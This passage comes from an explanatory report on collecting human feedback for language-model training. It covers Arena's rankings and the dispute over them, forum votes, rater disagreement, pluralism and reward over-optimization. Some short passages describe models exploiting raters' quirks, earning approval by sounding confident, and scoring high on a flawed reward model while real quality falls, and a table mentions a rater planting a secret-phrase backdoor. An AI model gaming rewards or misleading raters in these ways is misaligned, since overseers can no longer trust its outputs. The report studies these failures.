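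The complaints may be more useful than this experiment shows. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones written by Llama. The model was therefore revising Llama's answers in response to complaints about ChatGPT's. A company that trains on conversations with its own model wouldn't have this mismatch.

Training on filtered rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user test, compared with 2.5 points without filtering. Users sometimes gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, so the researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original answer. The method therefore requires an already trained reward model.

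Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This gives large companies a clear advantage over projects that can recruit only a handful of people.

Jin and colleagues also report that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But in that experiment they simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution, using existing human labels to find it. Real users who need help with a problem often can't spot the faulty step.

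### How Arena turns votes into rankings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena before it took its present name. Visitors can use leading models for free, and they supply prompts and votes in return. Arena's *How It Works* describes the main mode, called a battle, in which a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before seeing which models wrote them. Hiding the names stops people from favoring a model because they like the company that made it.

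The website could rank models by the share of battles they win, but a model that often met weak opponents would then rank too high. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, with one score for each AI model rather than one for each answer. It puts the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

R is a model's score. Ignoring ties, a lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means they should prefer it only slightly more than half the time.

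The formula can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B in three battles out of four, its odds are 3 to 1. If B has the same odds against C, A's odds against C should be 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which means A should win 90% of the time.

An undated policy page from LMArena lists over 3 million votes. Angelopoulos reported that by June 2026 the platform had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors.

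Arena also sells AI developers and other companies evaluations of how people rate their models in fields such as law, medicine and software engineering. A January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that customers pay by usage, so this income may not recur. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

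Angelopoulos argues that this business keeps the platform free and independent. It also means that Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, complaining that voters favour answers that look impressive over correct ones. In one of its examples, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells paid ratings, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence also suggests that Arena votes depend on style.

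### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

A high rank on Arena brings publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million battles involving 243 models and argued that Arena's practices gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena.

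Developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private Meta models in the month before Llama 4 came out, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic groups.

Picking the best of many scores gives an advantage even if all the models are equally good, because some happen to draw more favorable voters. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulations suggested bigger gains, but the paper reports these inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

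Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. It also objected that the simulated gains depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but developers still gain an advantage from finding the version that best suits Arena's visitors. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best model. However, the best model for its visitors may not be the best for everyone else. In one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

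In another objection to Arena's first response, Willison argued that if companies can quietly withdraw their weaker models, the public loses useful information about how reliably those companies build good ones.

A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, while others could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Running more private models also brings in more prompts, as when Cohere went from one private version to three and its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

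These prompts can help a developer prepare, because people ask the same things repeatedly. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it said the researchers had claimed. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models, which anyone can download, separately from fully open-source ones, which received 8.9%. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it deliberately shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

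**Training on Arena data.** To test how much the data could help, the researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena. They compared the resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

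| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training on Arena data helps models do well on Arena without making them better overall. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would have risen on the real leaderboard.

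Arena's objection is fair. The experiment also relied on a multiple-choice test, which can't show whether a model has become better at conversation, so some of the gain could be real improvement that would help users elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that access to Arena data can be valuable, so unequal access is a problem.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explicitly allows all developers to test several versions, subject to capacity. Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had in effect retired, although its code listed only 47. Arena did not adopt their main proposal, to publish the score of every model tested. Developers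 can still withdraw a private model, and Arena shares the results only with them.

### Votes on public forums

People were voting on answers online long before chatbots existed. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. It paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. This produced about 15 million comparisons without paid raters, over ten times as many as Meta bought for Llama 2.

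In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each forum, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on the RewardBench test, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave a score of 83.3, so the model learned something about good answers in general from judgements about maths answers.

The team then trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on the full dataset. The value of more votes depended on what the researchers were testing.

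| Type of test | Effect of more forum votes |
|---|---|
| Finding planted errors and answers that miss the point | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Recognising correct answers in maths, code and science | None for the smallest model, mixed for the middle one, steady improvement for the largest |
| Predicting the preferences of people or AI judges | No steady improvement at any size |

The last row is surprising, since the training data consisted entirely of people's preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, it improved on the second group and relied less on length, which made it worse at predicting judges who favour long answers.

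To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the predictions for length and formatting. This made a big difference on Arena votes and on judgements by GPT-4, but hardly any on HelpSteer2, a dataset from trained annotators with strict quality checks. The result supports Surge AI's complaint that appearance sways Arena's voters, but not its claim that most of their votes are wrong. More forum data still didn't help after the adjustment, and Wang and colleagues did not establish why.

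Like OpenAssistant's volunteers, forum users judged answers written by people, not by an AI model. Wang and colleagues also tried training on the forum votes first, then on existing comparisons of AI answers. The next table shows how often the largest model picked the right answer with and without this first stage.

| Comparisons in the second stage | Arena votes, without → with forum stage | Maths solutions, without → with forum stage |
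|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% |
| About 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% |

The forum votes helped most on maths and when other data was scarce. But on both tests, 15 million forum votes combined with 7,000 comparisons of AI answers did worse than 800,000 such comparisons alone. Free votes can replace some of the comparisons a developer would otherwise have to buy, but not all of them.

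### Manipulation, consent and privacy

Anonymous users risk very little by giving dishonest feedback, whereas contract raters could lose their jobs for it. Someone who wants to promote a model on Arena only has to recognise it, perhaps by its style or by asking which company made it, and vote for it each time.

A few dozen fake votes can matter when a model is new. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score. If a model wins exactly half of 950 honest votes and its supporters add 50 fake ones, it has 525 wins out of 1,000, which raises its score by about 17 points against equally strong opponents. That is as large as the gap between Cohere's two identical models, which had four other models ranked between them. The effect shrinks as more honest votes arrive, unless the supporters keep adding fake ones. Arena's research list includes a paper on attacks against leaderboards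 and ways to limit them.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages are open to the same abuse. A group could mark accurate answers on a political topic as bad, or write complaints designed to teach a model something harmful. Jin and colleagues' filter would remove many such complaints, but a strict filter can also discard feedback from honest users with unusual preferences.

Honest users may not realise who receives their feedback. Arena tells visitors that it collects their prompts and shares some of their feedback with developers. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also gives the developer conversation data to help improve the model. It first uses automatic tools to remove personal and sensitive information, but such tools can't detect everything that might identify someone. Arena's help page recommends leaving sensitive information out of prompts.

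WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. People who voted on Stack Exchange years ago never agreed to have their votes used for reward models. However, WorldPM needs only the vote totals, which reveal little about individual voters.

Conversations reveal much more about a user than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does, but a developer can't learn from a rating without also keeping the prompt and the answer. Jin and colleagues' user profiles reveal even more, because they combine many conversations into a description of one person. Jin and colleagues name privacy-preserving personalisation as a task for future work. The need for it is greatest when people ask for deeply personal advice, which is also where flattery does the most harm. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT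 for this kind of advice.

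## Disagreement, error and whose preferences are counted

People who compare the same two answers often choose differently. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, some from unclear questions and some from differences in values. A developer who treats all of it as carelessness will spend money on a remedy that doesn't address the other two causes.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to cook tonight, and three raters choose between an answer suggesting steak and one suggesting lentil curry. Ana clicks on the steak without reading either answer. Ben picks the steak because he assumes the user is in a hurry, which the prompt doesn't mention. Chloe picks the curry because she thinks eating meat is wrong. The data contains two votes for steak and one for curry, but not the reasons for them.

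Adding raters fixes the errors of people like Ana who click at random, because their clicks land on both answers equally often and cancel out, leaving the attentive votes to decide. If the question is unclear and raters have to guess whether the user is in a hurry, adding raters only gives a more accurate count of how many people guess that he is. A clearer prompt would help more. No number of raters can settle whether eating meat is wrong, because a majority vote only overrules the smaller side.

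The causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that people from different groups may consistently read the same ambiguous sentence differently. Unlike random clicks, this kind of disagreement follows a pattern that a model can learn.

### Carelessness explains only part of it

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) rechecked a sample of the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022 and found some clear mistakes. In one case, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater chose an answer that only discussed board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

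But mistakes like this were not the main reason for disagreement. Among the comparisons with low agreement, Yeh and colleagues attributed 28% to subjective questions, 29% to raters who valued different qualities, and 37% to raters who valued the same qualities but set different thresholds for them, which leaves 6% for everything else. In other cases both answers were harmful or wrong, but the original raters couldn't reject both, so they had to pick one more or less arbitrarily. A "both are bad" button would easily fix that.

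*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found similar causes in both. Raters differed over how to format an answer, matters of taste, whether the model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Such cases can be hard to find in published data. For example, the standard version of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, leaves out items with high disagreement.

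*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 AI models with people who had labelled texts for 14 research studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models agreed with a given person about 89% of the time on clear texts, but only 66% on texts that divided the human labellers. Boredom doesn't affect the models' labels, so the ambiguity probably lies in the texts or the instructions.

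Experts disagree too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies their differences rather than trying to remove them, and cites earlier work in which majority voting erased important differences between annotators.

### How often raters agree

The agreement rates in the table below are well above the 50% that random clicking would produce, but they measure different things. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, compared raters with one another and with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the InstructGPT raters and among a separate group who supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with those of their crowdworkers. *TaP* (2025), a study of how to generate preference data automatically, had people judge 300 items.

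| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
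| *TaP* | Human annotators with one another | Nearly 80% |

Ranking the projects by these numbers would be a mistake, because agreement depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In the summarising study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another no more often than their raters did.

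Agreement can also be much lower. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. The study compared each worker's scores with the average of the others' and reports an alpha of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A person's own judgments aren't always consistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, scored each conversation and then ranked the models. The model a person scored highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, although they had just read the same conversations.

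### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is not accuracy, but two assumptions connect them. The first is that every comparison has a right answer. The other is that raters make mistakes independently, each being right with probability p. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

If raters agree 73% of the time, the square root is about 0.68 and each rater is right about 84% of the time (p ≈ 0.84). The equation has a second solution, 16%, because raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often. The formula therefore works only if raters are right more often than not.

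It also assumes that both raters are equally accurate, which may not be true of the researchers and crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 63% agreement figure. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only about 66% of the time.

A majority vote can make up for individual mistakes. If three raters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to 84%. Using five raters instead of one cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%, but the developer pays for five times as many judgements.

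OpenAI's summarising team found that taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formulas predict about 78% if raters and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Voting wouldn't have helped if every disagreement had come from a pair with no better answer, so the raters must have made some mistakes. The team still usually collected one judgement per comparison because it preferred to cover more comparisons.

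### When raters make the same mistake

The test on summaries couldn't detect mistakes that raters and researchers had in common. Suppose one comparison in five misleads every rater, for example because a false answer sounds very confident. On the rest, each rater is right 87.5% of the time and errs independently. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but voting helps much less than it would if all their errors were independent.

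| Number of raters voting | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, with shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 80% |

The traps also make the raters look more accurate than they are. Each rater is right 70% of the time, so the two would agree 58% of the time if their mistakes were independent. They actually agree 82.5% of the time, because they always agree on the traps. Anyone who put 82.5% into the formula would conclude that each rater was right about 90% of the time.

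Testing a finished model with raters similar to those who trained it won't reveal mistakes that both groups share. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous" in 2019, because a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who both train and test it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the groups used in training to 69.6% on the new one. The reward models had therefore learned more than a few individuals' tastes, but they would also have learned any mistake common to all five groups.

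The majority of annotators is sometimes wrong. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people and AI models labelled conversations about harmful requests. The study examined all 91 cases in which the human majority disagreed with the model majority about the user's intent, and found two kinds of mistake that the human annotators made systematically.

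### Confidence, length and style

The best-known experiment on shared errors is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers told several language models to answer either cautiously or with great authority, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

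The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in confident answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that the cautious answers contained fewer. Confidence and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. In a related experiment, the researchers planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters correctly scored them lower over 97% of the time. The raters read the answers, but many didn't check the facts. When Hosking and colleagues compared error reports with overall scores, refusing to answer lowered a response's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

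Length also influences which answers people prefer. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being a person's favourite. An answer 100 characters longer than three otherwise equally attractive ones would win 34% of the time instead of 25%. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. After the researchers adjusted for length, specific, tailored content was the strongest predictor of high ratings, ahead of flattery.

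Other data shows a much weaker preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But most pairs in that data were of similar length, so raters had little opportunity to favour the longer answer.

Developers can't easily prevent such biases while collecting the data. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists an answer's length, formatting and opening words among the things that sway users' votes. It suggests publishing the data so that researchers can measure the biases and correct for them later. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that AI judges share several of these biases with people, so adding one to the panel may not break a tie in favour of the correct answer.

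### Problems that better data collection can and can't solve

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable problems, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would need something other than RLHF for a full solution. The table lists the main problems involving raters.

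| Problem | Type | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing representative raters | Tractable | OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers |
| Harmful opinions | Tractable | A model learns to pander to a rater's prejudice |
| Sabotage | Tractable | A rater rewards bad behaviour whenever a secret phrase appears |
| Lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Pay per task encourages people to cut corners |
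| Missing information | Tractable | A robot hand only appears to grasp an object because of the camera angle |
| Work too hard to judge | Fundamental | People miss serious errors in summaries even with unlimited time |
| Misleading answers | Fundamental | A model earns approval by sounding confident |
| Limited budgets | Fundamental | Judging long conversations properly costs more |
| One reward for a diverse society | Fundamental | The majority wins when preferences differ |

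Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary between their categories is blurry. Attention checks and fairer pay reduce carelessness but don't eliminate it. Their classification still fits the arithmetic above. Extra judgements help when people make random mistakes, but not when an answer fools everyone or when people want different things.

### Who the raters are

Early developers collected feedback from a narrow range of people. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey for OpenAI's summarising project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's later raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were between 25 and 34. They also report that 68% of Anthropic's raters were white, and cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear.

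To get feedback from a broader group, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The British and American samples had 300 people each and roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that the few countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Everyone had to speak English, and the whole sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

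Participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations, some on any topic they liked and some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores.

The ranking of the models depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well on controversial topics but not on everyday ones. People also disagreed when they asked the same question, as did the 14 participants who asked "Does God exist?"

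In another experiment, the researchers simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 chose worse models than groups of 100, and a group of men tended to choose worse models for women and non-binary people. A group of 100 white Americans chose models that were slightly better on average for the whole population than those a representative group chose, but worse for everyone who wasn't white.

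No model came close to being everyone's first choice. When the most popular model in the American sample was shown alongside three randomly chosen others, people chose it only 45% of the time.

These differences tend to last. PRISM-X followed up with 530 people from the original study two years later, and 92% said their description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

### Whose answers are on offer

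Even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model never writes a religious reply, raters can't choose it, and the reward model can't learn that some people would prefer it.

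Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the answers to express opposing values, such as tradition and secular reason, or a balance between them.

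People's choices varied widely in every country, but the answers from the 21 AI models that the researchers tested did not. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When the models wrote four answers to the same prompt, usually none expressed traditional values.

To address this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of generating each separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets learned to favour a chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model, whereas training on ordinary sets barely changed them. Because an AI judge made the choices, the training experiment tested the answers rather than human raters.

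Meta then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It hired 3,603 annotators from the same five countries through a data labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. They made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. In PRISM and Anthropic's data, only one person judged each prompt.

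### One score for two groups

An ordinary reward model has no way to represent such a split. Return to the user who is grieving, and suppose 60% of raters are secular and 40% are religious. Each group prefers its own kind of reply 90% of the time. Across all raters, the secular reply wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

or 58% of comparisons. As Pukdee and colleagues proved, training settles on the scores that best fit the overall rates. The secular reply's score will be higher by log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model then predicts a 58% preference for everybody, which is wrong for both groups. If the groups were the same size, the gap would be zero, and the reward model would treat a choice that nearly everyone cares about as a matter of indifference.

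Reinforcement learning makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the starting model writes both replies equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has strength β = 0.1. With a reward difference of 0.32, the policy that best trades off reward against the penalty is exp(0.32 / 0.1), or about 25, times as likely to give the secular reply as the religious one. It therefore gives the secular reply 96% of the time, although 40% of the raters belong to the group that usually prefers the religious one.

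Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Add a third reply that first asks whether the user finds comfort in faith, and suppose people would score the replies out of 10 like this:

| Reply | Secular raters (60%) | Religious raters (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Religious | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Asks about faith first | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

If everyone votes according to these scores, the secular reply beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. A reward model trained on the votes ranks it first, even though the third reply would satisfy almost everyone. Collecting scores instead of votes could reveal the compromise, but only if different people mean the same thing by a 9.

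### Representative samples, separate models and deliberation

A representative sample is the most obvious response to a narrow group of raters. It stops a developer from mistaking the tastes of 40 contractors for those of the public. But it doesn't resolve disagreement within the public, because the 40% in the example would lose just as badly in a perfectly representative sample. Someone also has to decide which public to represent. A sample that matches the world's population would give Americans little weight in a product that many of them use.

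Developers could instead train separate models for different groups or people. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used participants' earlier ratings to train a model that adjusted its answers to each person. They compared it with a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, an ordinary Llama model, and Llama with facts about the user in its prompt. Participants didn't know which model was which.

| Model | Share of first choices |
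|---|---|
| Trained on each person's ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with facts about the user | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on a diverse group's ratings. Personalizing the model added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale, possibly because the original PRISM answers were too similar to reveal how people's preferences differed. Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they tried to teach models particular values from the same data.

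Separate models have other drawbacks. They require a record of each person's preferences, and the participants were much more comfortable with methods that use their deliberate ratings than with methods that infer things about them. A personal model's answers may also just reflect what its user wants to hear. Some choices, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, affect people other than the user.

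A less drastic option is to keep one model but have the judge predict how opinion divides. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to estimate the full spread of human preferences, on the grounds that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in values. A developer would then see the 58 to 42 split instead of a single winner. But the chatbot still has to give one reply, so someone must choose a rule for turning the split into a decision.

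Deliberation means letting raters talk before they decide. In OpenAI's summarising project, researchers agreed about 73% of the time when they judged alone, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion can uncover a mistake that a vote would miss, for instance when only one person has noticed a false claim. But the researchers were colleagues with a common goal, judging summaries. People who disagree about religion may not converge, and if they do, the less confident may have given in.

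Discussion is also slow. If five people discuss each comparison for ten minutes, 1,000 comparisons take about 833 hours of paid time. A group could save time by agreeing on general rules for raters to apply, but people who support the same rule may still choose different answers. In the PRISM data, the qualities participants had called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for their choices in conversations.

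## How much a model gains from more feedback

Experiments with human raters suggest that each additional batch of comparisons helps less than the one before. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found a gain of about 1.8% per doubling for answers to questions. The same gain soon becomes expensive because each doubling requires twice as many new comparisons as the last. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 16,000 takes 8,000 new ones, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes 32,000.

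A more accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in the policy, because reinforcement learning favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

### Over-optimization in numbers

Measuring this effect directly would require people to judge huge numbers of answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

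They optimised using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is chosen. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the chosen answers still differ from typical ones. Their KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

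best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes then reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |

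The gain initially rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, peaks, and then disappears. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. The top-scoring answer probably scored so high partly because of a lucky error, so it's usually worse than its score suggests. Under the researchers' simple assumptions, noise slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

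The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, didn't raise the peak in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

The same rise and fall appears when people judge the quality. In OpenAI's summarising project, raters eventually liked the summaries less as the reward model's score rose. The problem also affects DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

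With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

### A law for the number of comparisons

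Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The amount of feedback data and how far training can move the policy both limit how much a model gains, so increasing one helps little when the other is small.

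The derivation simplifies by assuming a large pool of possible answers whose real quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The starting policy chooses among the relevant answers independently of their quality, so the answers it chooses have average quality μ. The trained policy can use the M comparisons to choose better answers, and Δ is its average gain over μ.

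**The limit from the KL budget.** A policy that has to stay close to the starting policy can't pick good answers much more often than the starting policy does. A standard inequality from information theory turns this into numbers. For every positive number t,

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Since this holds for every t, it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2K)/σ. Each term then equals σ√(K/2), and together they give

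Δ ≤ σ√(2K)

**The limit from the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy knows nothing about the rest of the pool, so choosing from it yields only μ on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to any given prompt. Even if the policy knew their exact quality, it could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for prompts with no relevant compared answer adds 1 inside the logarithm:

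Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

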